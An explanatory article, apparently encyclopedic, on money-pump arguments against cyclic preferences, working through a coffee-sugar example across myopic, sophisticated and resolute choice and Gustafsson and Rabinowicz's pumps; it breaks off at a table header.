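# Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice with cyclic preferences

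## What are cyclic preferences, and how do they make a money pump?

A person has cyclic preferences if she strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In decision theory, these are the standard example of preferences that seem to work against the person who holds them. A trader can offer her a series of paid swaps, each of which she wants, that leaves her with what she had at the start but less money. Decision theorists call such a series a money pump, and many have taken it as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational. Others reply that the pump works only on people who choose carelessly, and that someone who looks ahead, or who makes a plan and keeps to it, can have cyclic preferences without losing money.

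To prefer A to B strictly, written A ≻ B, is to rank A above B, with no tie. According to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), someone strictly prefers A to B if she would judge A, and not B, worth choosing when those were her only two options. Such a preference leaves open what she would choose if a third were also available. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes 1955), where the first money pump appeared, treats a preference as a standing disposition and particular choices as evidence of it. If each choice showed only a preference held at that moment, nobody could show that a person's ranking of three things runs in a circle, since she might have changed her mind between choices.

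### The coffee case

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives an example of cyclic preferences. A coffee drinker can have one lump of sugar (A), two lumps (B) or three (C). She cannot taste the difference between one lump and two, or between two and three, but she can taste the difference between one and three. She prefers the sweeter coffee when she can taste the difference, and otherwise prefers less sugar to keep her intake down. She therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

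Numbers make the structure easy to check. Give each cup a sweetness score equal to its lumps, so 1, 2 and 3, and suppose that she can taste a difference of 2 but nothing smaller. Writing s(X) for the score of cup X, her preferences follow one rule:

X ≻ Y if s(X) − s(Y) ≥ 2, or if the scores lie less than 2 apart and s(X) < s(Y).

- A against B: the scores are 1 and 2, too close to taste, so the cup with less sugar wins and A ≻ B.
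- B against C: the scores are 2 and 3, again too close to taste, so B ≻ C.
- C against A: the scores are 3 and 1, she can taste the difference, and the sweeter cup wins, so C ≻ A.

Put together, A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

Sugar intake is a weak preference term here, a consideration that decides between options only when weightier considerations are close to tied. Taste decides between A and C, but intake decides between A and B and between B and C, where the drinker can't taste the difference, and this produces the cycle. In moving from C to B and then from B to A, she twice gives up some sweetness without noticing, but the two steps add up to a difference in taste that she would never accept in a single step. The cycle requires both considerations. If only taste counted, she would be indifferent between A and B and between B and C while preferring C to A, which is odd but not a cycle of strict preferences.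 If only intake counted, she would rank the cups A, B, C from best to worst. The cycle also depends on how small a difference she can taste. If she could taste a difference of one lump, she would rank the cups C, B, A, and if she couldn't taste a difference of two, she would rank them A, B, C.

No scale of value can represent all of the drinker's preferences. If u(X) measured how much she wants cup X, then u(A) would have to exceed u(B), u(B) exceed u(C), and u(C) exceed u(A), which would make u(A) greater than itself. Cyclic preferences therefore conflict with expected utility theory, according to which a rational agent ranks options by the probability-weighted average of such numbers. The drinker violates a requirement that Gustafsson calls Three-Step Acyclicity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then it is not the case that Z ≻ X.

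A money pump also requires a payment, so let A− be the cup with one lump and a cent less in the drinker's purse. She prefers A to A− because the coffee is the same and she has a cent more. She prefers A− to B because having one lump fewer matters more to her than a cent. The taste of C was enough for her to prefer it to A, and it is enough for her to prefer it to A− too. In symbols, A ≻ A− ≻ B and C ≻ A−.

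Gustafsson argues that a person who strictly prefers X to Y does so by some margin, so she must be willing to accept some loss, perhaps a tiny one, to get X instead of Y. This answers the objection that a person with cyclic preferences could simply refuse ever to pay for a swap. The loss can be in anything she cares about, not only money. If what she cares about comes only in units too large to give up, the trader can ask her to accept a small chance of losing one.

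### Other sources of cycles

The coffee drinker gives one consideration priority over the other, but cycles can also arise when all considerations count equally. Suppose a tenant comparing three flats, X, Y and Z, prefers whichever is better on more criteria. From best to worst, the flats rank X, Y, Z on rent, Y, Z, X on size, and Z, X, Y on quiet. Then X beats Y on rent and quiet, Y beats Z on rent and size, and Z beats X on size and quiet. Condorcet found the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century, with voters in place of criteria. The majorities don't have to be narrow. Rabinowicz describes a version with a hundred options and a hundred criteria in which each option beats the next in the cycle by ninety-nine criteria to one.

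A critic could blame the cycle on the crudeness of weighing criteria by counting them. Schumm's 1987 example, as Rabinowicz retells it, avoids this objection. Three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments each hold a red, a blue and a green ball. The buyer cannot tell closely similar shades apart, and she prefers one shade to another only when she can see the difference. Among the blue balls, she can tell apart only those in boxes 1 and 2, and she prefers the one in box 2. Among the green balls, she can tell apart only those in boxes 2 and 3, and she prefers the one in box 3. Among the red balls, she can tell apart only those in boxes 3 and 1, and she prefers the one in box 1. So she prefers box 2 to box 1, box 3 to box 2 and box 1 to box 3. Each preference follows from the very modest principle that one box is preferable to another if it is better in some respect and no different in the others.

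Longer chains work in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears an electrical device with settings from 0 to 1000 and receives $10,000 each time he moves up by one. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at every step he prefers to take the money, yet he prefers setting 0 to the agony of setting 1000 with all the money. Rabinowicz discusses a similar case of people who wear out a lawn by cutting across it. He points out that the cycle does not require the lawn to take strict priority over saving time, since the time saved may outweigh slight damage to the grass. It is enough that no single crossing makes a visible difference and that the time saved by many crossings would not make up for a ruined lawn.

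These cases matter to the dispute about rationality because each chooser has an understandable reason for every preference between two options, rather than being confused or capricious.

### Four ways of choosing over time

Decision theorists represent a series of choices as a decision tree. Each point where the agent may have to choose is a node, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. A plan specifies in advance a choice at every node the agent would reach by following it. People with the same preferences may choose differently in the same tree, depending on what they consider at each node.

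The modern discussion of these differences goes back to a problem about saving in Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A consumer has to spread a fixed stock of goods over time, and she gives less weight to pleasures the further off they are. Unless she discounts the future at a constant rate, the plan that looks best to her today will generally not be the one that looks best next month, even if everything turns out as she expected. Strotz calls her a spendthrift if she fails to notice this and keeps abandoning her plans. If she does notice, she can precommit by closing off her later options, as Odysseus did when he had his crew tie him to the mast, or she can choose the best plan that she will actually carry out, which Strotz calls consistent planning.

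The terms "naive choice" and "sophisticated choice" grew out of this work, and Gustafsson traces them to Pollak in 1968 and Hammond in 1976. A naive chooser sets out on the plan that looks best now, without asking whether they will later leave it. A sophisticated chooser predicts their later choices and takes them into account now, usually by backward induction, which means working out the choice at the last node first and then working back to the start.

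Myopic choice means judging each offer as if it were the only choice one would ever make. Gustafsson uses the term in this sense, following Dow (1984) and McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz also has "myopia" in his title, but there the word concerns the discounting of distant pleasures. Myopic and naive choice are easy to confuse, since both lead people into trouble they could have foreseen. A myopic chooser compares only the two options in front of her, while a naive chooser considers every outcome she could still reach, picks one and takes the first step towards it.

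Resolute choice means adopting a plan and following it, even where one would have chosen differently without it. McClennen proposed it in a 1985 paper and defended it at length in his 1990 book. Unlike Odysseus, who was tied to the mast, nothing prevents a resolute chooser from abandoning her plan. All the options at each node are open to her, and she passes up the ones that her plan excludes.

The coffee drinker has the same preferences at every node, so if she ends up worse off, it isn't because she changed her mind. Strotz's consumer, by contrast, values a given day differently as it comes nearer, so her earlier and later selves disagree.

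### The Standard Money Pump

The drinker starts with A, and a trader makes her up to three offers, stopping as soon as she turns one down. Gustafsson calls this decision tree the Standard Money Pump.

| Node | She holds | She is free to take | If she refuses, she ends with | If she accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | A | she goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | C | B | C | she goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | B | A−, that is, A for one cent | B | she ends with A− |

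There are four plans: refuse the first trade and keep A, accept one trade and stop with C, accept two and stop with B, or accept all three and end with A−.

Suppose the drinker is myopic. At node 1 she compares C with A, prefers C and accepts. At node 2 she compares B with C, prefers B and accepts again. At node 3 she compares A− with B, prefers A− and pays her cent for the cup with one lump. She has followed her preferences at every node, but she has paid for the cup she started with, which she could have kept for free by refusing the first offer.

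One cent is trivial, but if the trader starts again and her preferences survive the loss, a thousand rounds will cost her ten dollars. In other versions, the trader pays for every swap. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a man with $100 and cyclic preferences among three types of computer pays a dollar per exchange, and after three exchanges he has his original type of computer and $97. The amount matters little to the argument, because paying anything at all for what one could have kept for free is supposed to be damning.

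A naive chooser considers the whole decision tree before she moves, but that is not enough to protect her from the money pump. She has to aim for one of four outcomes, A, B, C or A−, and she prefers C to A, B to C, A to B, and both A and C to A−. Since she prefers some other outcome to each of the four, she needs a choice rule, which determines which options in a set she may choose. Gustafsson considers a rule that permits A, B and C but excludes A−. This seems right, since A− is worse than A and has no compensating advantage.

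If she aims for B, she plans to accept the first two swaps and then stop. Those swaps go as planned, and she reaches node 3 with B. A is no longer available, so she must choose between B and A−. She prefers A−, so she pays the cent and swaps again. She ends with the one outcome she had ruled out at the start, because she had ruled it out only while A was available, and her first swap removed A. She didn't foresee this because she never asked whether she would actually stop at B.

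The naive chooser won't necessarily be money-pumped. If she had aimed for A, she would have refused the first offer and avoided the pump. But her choice rule equally permits aiming for the other outcome, so she would have avoided it only by luck.

### The first money pump

Davidson and colleagues give the original example of a money pump, in which a department head offers a Mr. S. three posts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. Mr. S. prefers the higher rank when the salaries are $500 apart, but the higher salary when they are $1,000 apart. He therefore prefers full to associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full, a cycle much like the coffee drinker's. The department head lets him move up from assistant to associate professor for a bribe of $25, and from associate to full professor for another $25. The story ends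 when the department head remarks that Mr. S. would surely rather be an assistant professor and offers to arrange that too, for a further payment. Davidson and colleagues credit the idea to Norman Dalkey of the RAND Corporation.

Their main argument was that choosing rationally means choosing an option to which one prefers no other. Mr. S. prefers another post to each of the three, so he cannot choose rationally among them. Gustafsson finds it unclear whether they meant the story of the bribes to show that Mr. S. pays for what he could have kept for free. On one reading, they told it only to illustrate that he would regret any choice he made. The name "money pump" came a decade later, in a 1965 paper by Edwards, Lindman and Phillips.

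The complaint that Mr. S. has no rational choice depends on a view about how to choose among three options, which a defender of cycles can reject by supplying another choice rule. The money pump argument doesn't depend on such a view when the chooser is myopic, because she only ever faces two options at a time.

### Exploitable and irrational

Rabinowicz separates two claims in what he calls the orthodox view. Exploitability is the claim that a trader can lead someone with cyclic preferences through a series of exchanges that leaves her where she started, but with less money. Irrationality is the claim that this vulnerability shows her preferences to be irrational. The money-pump argument depends on both claims, and its critics have attacked each.

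Schick objected to Exploitability in 1986, arguing that a person who sees where the offers are leading can turn one down and stop the pump. Rabinowicz argued similarly in 1995, but in 1997 he devised a pump that works even on people who look ahead, and he has accepted Exploitability since. He still doubts Irrationality, because people can judge a preference by its grounds as well as its consequences. If the drinker has good grounds for each of her preferences, the loss of a cent does not obviously cancel them. Davidson and colleagues anticipated this argument. They granted that Mr. S. may have good reasons for each paired comparison, but denied that such reasons could ever justify the whole set.

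Rabinowicz argues by analogy with belief that exploitable attitudes can be reasonable. Suppose that someone has evidence that brainwashing will soon make her too sceptical about some matter. It seems perfectly rational for her to distrust the opinion she expects to have then, yet a bookmaker can exploit the gap between her present and future opinions with a series of bets that she is certain to lose overall. Rabinowicz notes that the analogy has a weak point, since the person with cyclic preferences expects no such deterioration.

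He therefore adds a second comparison, with a married couple who share their property but make decisions separately. In the coffee example, the wife would prefer C to A and A to B, and the husband would prefer B to C. Neither has cyclic preferences. A trader lets the wife swap A for C, then lets the husband swap C for B, and finally trades the wife A− for B. The couple have lost a cent, though neither has acted irrationally. Rabinowicz suggests that a single person's choices at different times may be related in a similar way, so that each can be rational although together they lead to a loss.

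Gustafsson accepts both orthodox claims, and his reply to a related defence by Hedden is relevant to the couple. Hedden compared the victim of a money pump to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, who each choose rationally but end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Gustafsson objects that the players get into difficulty because they want different things. A person's successive selves in the pump all have the same preferences, and each knows what the earlier ones chose, so they should have no trouble coordinating. Like the players, the husband and wife want different things. They disagree about B and C, and the trader profits from the disagreement. The coffee drinker loses her cent without disagreeing with anyone, which makes the structure of her preferences much more likely to be at fault, although it does not answer the point about grounds.

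Rabinowicz and Gustafsson agree that in a fair test, the victim must know in advance everything the trader knows about the coming offers, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality. The case of the myopic drinker doesn't meet this standard. Even if she saw the whole decision tree beforehand, she would ignore it, so her loss may show a fault in how she chooses rather than in her preferences. A sophisticated drinker who reasons back from the third offer would swap A for C and stop there, without paying anything.

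## Does looking ahead stop the pump?

To look ahead, the drinker has to know which offers are coming, and a fair test of her preferences requires that she know. Rabinowicz says in *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch Books* that a money pump has to show that her preferences work to her disadvantage by her own standards, given the information she has. The trader must therefore tell her the whole decision tree before the first offer, including what will follow if she accepts and if she refuses.

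In *A Deluxe Money Pump*, Dougherty imagines an ice cream seller, Mr Whippee, whose customer Jones has cyclic preferences among vanilla, strawberry and chocolate. He tells her about every swap in advance and lets her set the fee, as long as she pays something. He may even be a kindly old man who wants all his customers to have the flavour they like. Jones still loses money if she judges each offer on its merits, so the loss doesn't depend on deceit or ill will.

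Schick objects that someone who sees where the offers are leading can turn one down, but the objection doesn't specify which one. Dougherty takes it as advice to refuse the first offer, which would let the drinker keep A for free, but she can do better by using backward induction.

### The Standard Money Pump solved backwards

The drinker starts with the last node, where no prediction is necessary, and works back.

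- At node 3 she would hold B and could swap it for A−. No further offers follow, so she only has to compare the two cups. She prefers A− and would pay.
- At node 2 she would hold C and could swap it for B. She has just worked out that she wouldn't keep B, because she would go on to swap it for A−. Accepting therefore means ending with A−, and refusing means ending with C. She prefers C and would refuse.
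- At node 1 she holds A and can swap it for C. She now knows that she would keep C, and she prefers it to A, so she accepts.

The sophisticated drinker trades once, ends with C and pays nothing. At node 2, she compares C with A−, the cup that taking B would lead to. The myopic drinker goes wrong there because she compares C only with B, the cup on offer.

This reasoning works only if she knows her own preferences, expects them to stay the same, and never faces a tie. She must also trust herself to choose rationally later, and judge each node only by what she can still reach from it, which is the principle of separability. At node 3, for example, it makes no difference to her that she once held A and could have kept it.

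The result doesn't depend on her preferring C to A−. If she preferred A− to C, she would expect to accept at both later nodes and finish with A−. At node 1 she would be choosing between A− and A, so she would refuse the first swap and keep A.

Rabinowicz gives a general reason why a sophisticated chooser never ends up worse off than she started in a pump of this kind, however many options the cycle contains and however many rounds the trader plans. If she refuses the first offer, the series ends and she keeps what she has. She correctly predicts what she will end up with if she accepts, and she accepts only if she prefers that to what she has.

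If every swap carries a fee, she will also stop before completing a single round. Suppose she expected to go round the cycle and finish with C after paying four fees. She would already have held C after the first fee, and could have kept it by refusing the next offer. Having the same cup and paying three fewer fees is better, so she would have stopped there.

### A persistent trader

Both of these arguments depend on a refusal ending the offers. In the Money Pump with Repeated Offers, which Rabinowicz published in 2000, if the drinker refuses a swap, the trader makes the same offer again at the next stage. If she accepts, he moves on to the next swap in the cycle. She knows that he will make exactly three offers. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) simplifies the pump so that only the last swap in the cycle costs anything, which makes the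 swaps the same as in the Standard Money Pump: A for C, C for B, and B for A−.

The tree has seven nodes. The table lists them in the order a sophisticated drinker solves them, and its last two columns show the cup she would end up with, given her choices at any later nodes.

| Node | Her earlier answers | She holds | Offer | Final cup if she accepts | Final cup if she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
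| 4 | yes, yes | B | A− | A− | B |
| 5 | yes, no | C | B | B | C |
| 6 | no, yes | C | B | B | C |
| 7 | no, no | A | C | C | A |
| 2 | yes | C | B | A− | B |
| 3 | no | A | C | B | C |
| 1 | none | A | C | A− | B |

In every row she prefers the cup she gets by accepting. At nodes 4 to 7 the trader makes his last offer, and she accepts because she prefers the cup he offers to the one she holds. At node 2 she knows that accepting leads to node 4 and so to A−, while refusing leads to node 5 and so to B. She prefers A−, so she accepts. At node 3 accepting leads to node 6 and B, while refusing leads to node 7 and C, so she accepts there too. At node 1 accepting therefore leads to A− and refusing leads to B, so she accepts. She makes all three swaps and pays a cent for the cup she started with.

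The final cup depends only on how many swaps she makes. With none she keeps A, with one she has C, with two she has B, and with three she has A−. Since she will accept every later offer, refusing one now means making one fewer swap, which leaves her with the previous cup in the cycle, one she likes less. To keep A she would have to refuse all three offers, and she can foresee that she would accept the third and take C.

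Rabinowicz proves by induction that the same thing happens with cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as the payments stay too small to reverse a preference. The sophisticated drinker also never has to choose among three cups at once, so a special choice rule for larger sets wouldn't help her.

Skyrms had already made a similar point about betting in 1993. Levi and Maher had argued that someone who foresees a losing series of bets can decline the early ones. Skyrms replied that the bookmaker might make the later offer even if she declines the early bets. If he will, and she can predict that she will take it, then accepting the early bets may look better to her than refusing them. Rabinowicz came across this reply only after finishing his own paper.

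### Trust in one's future rationality

Backward induction assigns a choice to every node, including nodes that someone following it would never reach. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, calls such an assignment a strategy. A plan specifies only the choices along one path. The choices off the path matter in the pump with repeated offers because the drinker accepts the first offer based on a prediction of what she would do if she refused it. In the late 1980s the game theorist Ken Binmore and several others questioned whether a rational person can make such predictions.

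The difficulty arises at node 3, which the drinker can reach only by refusing the first offer. If backward induction is the rational way to choose, that refusal was irrational. At node 3 she would therefore have evidence that she doesn't always choose rationally, and it is hard to see why she should still be confident of choosing rationally at nodes 6 and 7. Without that confidence, she can't predict where accepting or refusing at node 3 would lead, and her reasoning at node 1 depended on that prediction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that she might in fact choose irrationally at later nodes, since irrational acts might corrupt her or become a habit.

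Gustafsson describes a set of predictions that would stop the pump. Suppose the drinker expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will irrationally refuse the next two and end with C, but that if she refuses it, she will choose rationally and end with B. She prefers B to C, so she should refuse. Accepting would therefore be irrational, and the bad choices she predicts would come only after another bad choice. Her expectations are consistent, she acts rationally on them, and she ends with B without paying anything. To exclude this case, one would have to assume that a rational person must keep trusting herself to choose rationally even after she has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

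Rabinowicz argued in 2000 that a short pump could avoid the problem, because only the last node comes after an irrational move, and what is rational at a last node doesn't depend on any prediction. This is true of the Standard Money Pump. Dougherty points out that it is false of the pump with repeated offers, because node 3 comes after an irrational refusal and is followed by further nodes.

Rabinowicz also suggested that someone firmly convinced of her own rationality could explain away one bad choice as an isolated mistake. Dougherty accepts that some people could do this, but others have less confidence in themselves, which a single lapse might destroy. The drinker also reaches node 7 by refusing twice, and two isolated mistakes in a row would be quite a coincidence. Before the first offer, she might think that if she reached node 7, the best explanation would be that she tends to choose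 irrationally. She would then have no basis for predicting a rational choice there. These replies mean that the pump with repeated offers is certain to work only on people whose trust in themselves is very robust, though they don't refute backward induction.

### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz designed the Upfront Money Pump to answer this objection. The trader makes his offers in reverse order, and this time the series ends when the drinker accepts one.

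| Node | She holds | She is free to take | If she accepts, she ends with | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A−, that is, A for one cent | A− | she goes on to node 2 |
| 2 | A | B | B | she goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | A | C | C | she ends with A |

If she reasons by backward induction, she accepts the first offer, even though paying a cent for the cup she already has looks absurd. At node 3 she would swap A for C. So at node 2, refusing would lead to C and accepting would give her B, which she prefers. At node 1, refusing would therefore lead to B, and accepting gives her A−. She prefers A− to B, so she pays the cent.

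She pays the cent to end the offers. If she kept her cup, A, she would trade it at the next node for B, even though she prefers A to B. Otherwise she would trade A for C at the last node, since she prefers C to A, and she would rather have B than C. Each later swap therefore gives her a reason to accept an earlier one.

A decision tree is BI-terminating (BI stands for backward induction) if, at every node, the choice that backward induction recommends ends the series. The Upfront Money Pump is BI-terminating, since the recommendation at every node is to accept, which ends the series. The objection does not apply here, even though nodes 2 and 3 can be reached only after an irrational move. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz can defend the solution without assuming anything about what the drinker would do or believe after such a move. They assume only that, at any node she can reach without choosing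 irrationally, she chooses rationally and trusts herself to do so at later nodes of this kind.

The proof works by contradiction:

1. Suppose that refusing at node 1 is rational. The drinker can then reach node 2 without an irrational move, so the assumption applies to her there.
2. Suppose that refusing at node 2 is rational as well. The assumption then also applies at node 3, so at node 2 she expects that she would take C at node 3.
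3. At node 2, refusing would therefore lead to C, while accepting would give her B. She prefers B, so refusing at node 2 is not rational, which contradicts step 2.
4. If refusing at node 1 is rational, then, she must take B at node 2, and at node 1 she expects to do so. Refusing at node 1 would therefore lead to B, while accepting gives her A−. She prefers A−, so refusing at node 1 is not rational, which contradicts step 1.

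It follows that refusing the first offer is irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that we can consistently suppose that accepting it is rational, in reply to the possible objection that accepting is irrational too and she therefore has no rational choice. She may well expect that she would take B after refusing, and if she does, accepting is rational.

The same method fails for the pump with repeated offers. Suppose it is rational for the drinker to refuse the first offer. She would then choose rationally afterwards and end with B. To get a contradiction, we would have to show that accepting would have led to A−, which she prefers to B. But if refusing is rational, accepting may be irrational, and the assumption doesn't cover what she does after an irrational move. If she accepted, she might end with C, as in Gustafsson's example, in which case she was right to refuse.

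Rabinowicz had come close to the Upfront Money Pump in 2001, with a tree in which someone with cyclic preferences turns down free money. In terms of the coffee case, the trader offers the drinker B for A, then C for B, and finally A+, a cup with one lump and an extra cent, for C. She starts with A, and any refusal ends the series. She would refuse the last swap because she prefers C to A+. She would therefore refuse the second because she prefers B to C, so she refuses the first because she prefers A to B. She keeps A, although she would have gained a cent by accepting all three swaps. This tree is BI-terminating, but it isn't a true money pump, because she passes up a gain rather than losing money to the trader. Rabinowicz still believed that a true money pump could not be BI-terminating, but the Upfront Money Pump is a counterexample.

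The Upfront Money Pump also works for longer cycles. Suppose someone prefers X₁ to X₂, X₂ to X₃, and so on down to Xₙ, which she prefers to X₁. She starts with X₁, and the trader first offers to let her keep it and to make no more offers if she pays a small fee. If she refuses, he offers her X₂, then X₃, and so on up to Xₙ. By the same reasoning, she pays the fee.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz leave open in their joint paper whether this loss shows that her preferences are irrational. In his own book, Gustafsson argues that it does, using two further principles. One is that it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by refusing every offer. The other is that preferences are irrational if they would force a person to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, whether or not she ever faces it. This second principle reflects the idea that a person's rationality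 shouldn't depend on luck, such as which traders she happens to meet. On this view, cyclic preferences can't be defended by pointing out that such traders are rare. Some critics object that the drinker couldn't have kept A in the relevant sense, because at node 1 she can't ensure that she will refuse later offers.

### The Ruinous Upfront Money Pump

A trader who repeats a pump can't always turn a trivial loss into a large one. Dougherty, who credits Caspar Hare with the point, notes that a victim who sets her own fee could pay $1 in the first round, 50 cents in the second, 25 cents in the third and so on. She would lose less than $2 however long the trader continued. To ruin her, the trader has to get her to keep paying her original price.

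Gustafsson and Rabinowicz show that a trader can take a fortune in one transaction. In their Ruinous Upfront Money Pump, the drinker again starts with A, and accepting any offer ends the series. The last three offers are, in order, A for three cents, B for two cents and C for one cent. She prefers C for one cent to keeping A, B for two cents to C for one, and A for three cents to B for two. The trader can put an offer of C for four cents before these, and she would take that too. He can keep adding earlier offers, each costing one cent more than the next, until the first is A for $1,000,000.02. The series then contains just over a hundred million offers, and if she reasons by backward induction, she accepts the first.

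This pump is also BI-terminating, so solving it doesn't require assuming that she would choose rationally after an irrational move. It does require her preferences to be very stable, because at every price she must be willing to pay one more cent for whichever of two neighbouring options in the cycle she prefers. Many people who would pay a cent for less sugar would presumably keep doing so, since each step never costs more than an extra cent. Quinn's self-torturer also reaches disaster through small steps, each of which he has reason to take, but he takes them one at a time and could stop at any setting. The drinker loses the whole million in her first choice, because of a chain of predictions about offers she will never receive.

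### Dougherty's Deluxe Money Pump

Dougherty had tried to avoid the problem of trust in another way, with a pump that works without backward induction. In terms of coffee, the drinker starts with one cup each of A, B and C. The trader offers her a C for her A, then a B for a C, and finally an A for a B plus one cent. He makes all three offers whatever she does. If she accepts them all, she ends up with the same three kinds of coffee and one cent less.

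Her argument for accepting the first offer doesn't depend on what she will do about the others, as the table shows.

| What she does about offers 2 and 3 | If she accepts offer 1 | If she refuses offer 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both | A, B, C, less a cent | A, A, B, less a cent |
| Accepts 2, refuses 3 | B, B, C | A, B, B |
| Refuses 2, accepts 3 | A, C, C, less a cent | A, A, C, less a cent |
| Refuses both | B, C, C | A, B, C |

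In every row, accepting gives her a C in place of an A and changes nothing else. Since she prefers C to A, accepting is better for her whatever she does later. Decision theorists call this dominance reasoning. It also applies to the second offer, where accepting always gives her a B in place of a C, and to the third, where it always gives her an A in place of a B and a cent. So she accepts all three offers, even if she has no confidence in her future rationality.

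Dougherty admits that the pump needs extra assumptions. The options must come in units that a person can own at the same time, so it doesn't work for choices such as which career to follow. The coffee drinker's preference between one more A and one more C must also stay the same however many cups she has. Dougherty gives the example of Smith, who escapes the pump because his preferences are cyclic among single pints of ice cream but not once he has two pints or more. Dougherty regrets that he can't extend the argument to Smith, whose preferences seem just as irrational. The coffee drinker may well be another exception, because she avoids sugar to keep her intake down, and the total might matter more to her with three cups than with one.

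The argument also assumes that her present choice has no effect on her later ones. If accepting the first offer would cause her to accept the others, and refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she ought to compare the top left outcome in the table with the bottom right one. She would then refuse and keep her three cups and her cent. According to Dougherty, her choices are independent in this way if they don't change her later preferences and she bases each choice solely on her preferences, whether or not she reasons well. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reply that this isn't enough, because a bad choice now could damage her rationality later, and an irrational person might turn down an offer just because she prefers to accept it.

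The assumption also excludes anyone who consults an earlier plan when deciding about later offers, since her earlier decision then affects what she does. Dougherty presents his pump as a complement to Rabinowicz's, so that a defender of cyclic preferences has to find fault with both backward induction and dominance reasoning. Cantwell's Three-Way Money Pump also works without backward induction, although its victim doesn't always end up paying for the thing she started with.

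### Final holdings in the three main pumps

In the Standard, Repeated Offers and Upfront pumps, the drinker starts with A and could keep it without paying. The table shows what she ends up with.

| | Standard | Repeated Offers | Upfront |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic drinker | A− | A− | C |
| Sophisticated drinker | C | A− | A− |

The myopic drinker accepts all three swaps in the Standard pump, as before. She also accepts all three in the pump with repeated offers, where the trader never has to repeat an offer because she never refuses one.

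In the Upfront pump, she first compares A− with A and refuses to pay for a cup she already has. She then compares B with A, prefers A and refuses again. Finally, she compares C with A, prefers C and accepts, so she ends with C and has paid nothing. She escapes the pump because the first two offers were worse than the cup she had, and she didn't consider what would happen after she refused them.

A naive drinker would also escape the Upfront pump if she used the choice rule that excludes A− while A is available. She would refuse the first offer, and the trader never offers A− again.

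The sophisticated drinker does better than the myopic one in the Standard pump, where she stops at C because she foresees that B would lead to A−. She does worse in the Upfront pump, where she pays to avoid choices that she correctly expects to make. Her loss in the pump with repeated offers is the least certain result in the table, because it depends on the contested assumption that she would still trust herself to choose rationally after choosing irrationally.

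Looking ahead is harmless when the drinker's preferences aren't cyclic. If she ranked the cups A, B, C from best to worst, backward induction would lead her to keep A for free in all three pumps. If she ranked them C, B, A, it would lead her to C in all three. This supports Gustafsson's view that the fault lies in the structure of her preferences.

Rabinowicz draws a more limited conclusion. He points out that these pumps work only on people who decide about each offer separately when it comes, whom he calls disunified. He therefore treats the money pump as advice to avoid cyclic preferences if one is going to decide that way. He thinks there is a strong case that rationality requires transitivity, which cyclic preferences violate, but that this case cannot rest on the pump. In each of the three trees, one path lets the drinker keep A without paying. She follows it by refusing the first offer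 in the Standard pump, and all three offers in the other two. The sophisticated drinker rules out the paths with three refusals because she predicts that she would leave them at the last node, where she could have C. If she could settle on such a path at the start and keep to it, she would not lose her cent.

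## Which plan does a resolute chooser adopt when every outcome is beaten by another?

As Rabinowicz describes McClennen's procedure, a resolute drinker begins with a list of every outcome she could reach in the tree, rather than with the last offer. She asks which of these would be worth choosing if she could pick directly from the whole list. She then adopts a plan that leads to one of the outcomes worth choosing and follows it at each node.

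Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* introduces the idea with an example from Hammond (1976). A man would most like to take a drug for a while and stop before it harms him. Failing that, he would rather never start than become an addict. Once he has started, though, he will prefer to go on. If he is naive, he starts, doesn't stop and becomes an addict. If he is sophisticated, he sees that he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. If he is resolute, he starts and then stops as planned, although by then he would rather continue. In McClennen's words, he treats his evaluation at the start "as dispositive of evaluation in the future". Lotito's *Resolute Choice in interaction* explains that a sophisticated person rules out plans that his later preferences would keep him from following, while a resolute person lets his plan limit what he does later.

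### The principle that each chooser gives up

McClennen designed resolute choice mainly for a problem about risk. In *Connections*, a chapter of his 1990 book, he presents it as a solution for people who evaluate options in ways that conflict with expected utility theory. In one of his examples, which Lotito works through, a gambler prefers $2,400 for certain to a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500, but prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. These preferences violate expected utility theory because the second pair of gambles is the first pair with each chance of winning multiplied by 0.34.

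The gambler can either take a ticket or play a game. The ticket gives her a 34% chance of $2,401 and otherwise $1. If she plays, there is a 66% chance that the game ends immediately and she gets nothing. Otherwise she goes on to a second stage, where she chooses between $2,400 for certain and a 33 in 34 chance of $2,500. Planning to gamble at the second stage gives her, overall, a 33% chance of $2,500, which is her favourite prospect. Planning to take the certain sum gives her a 34% chance of $2,400, which is worse than the ticket by a dollar whether she wins or loses.

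McClennen compares the three ways of choosing by means of three principles:

- **Agreement between choosing at once and choosing step by step.** The same plans are acceptable whether she commits to a whole plan in a single act or has to carry it out move by move. McClennen calls this normal-form/extensive-form coincidence.
- **Separability.** At a later node, she accepts exactly what she would accept if the rest of the tree were a new problem.
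- **Dynamic consistency.** At a later node that her acceptable plans allow her to reach, she accepts exactly the continuations of those plans.

The gambler can't satisfy agreement, separability and dynamic consistency together. If she could commit to a plan at once, she would commit to gambling at the second stage, so by the principle of agreement that plan is acceptable and the plan to take the certain sum is not. Separability requires her to take the certain sum if she reaches the second stage, because she would take it if offered the choice afresh, but dynamic consistency requires her to follow the acceptable plan and gamble.

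| Way of choosing | Principle given up | What she does | Her overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
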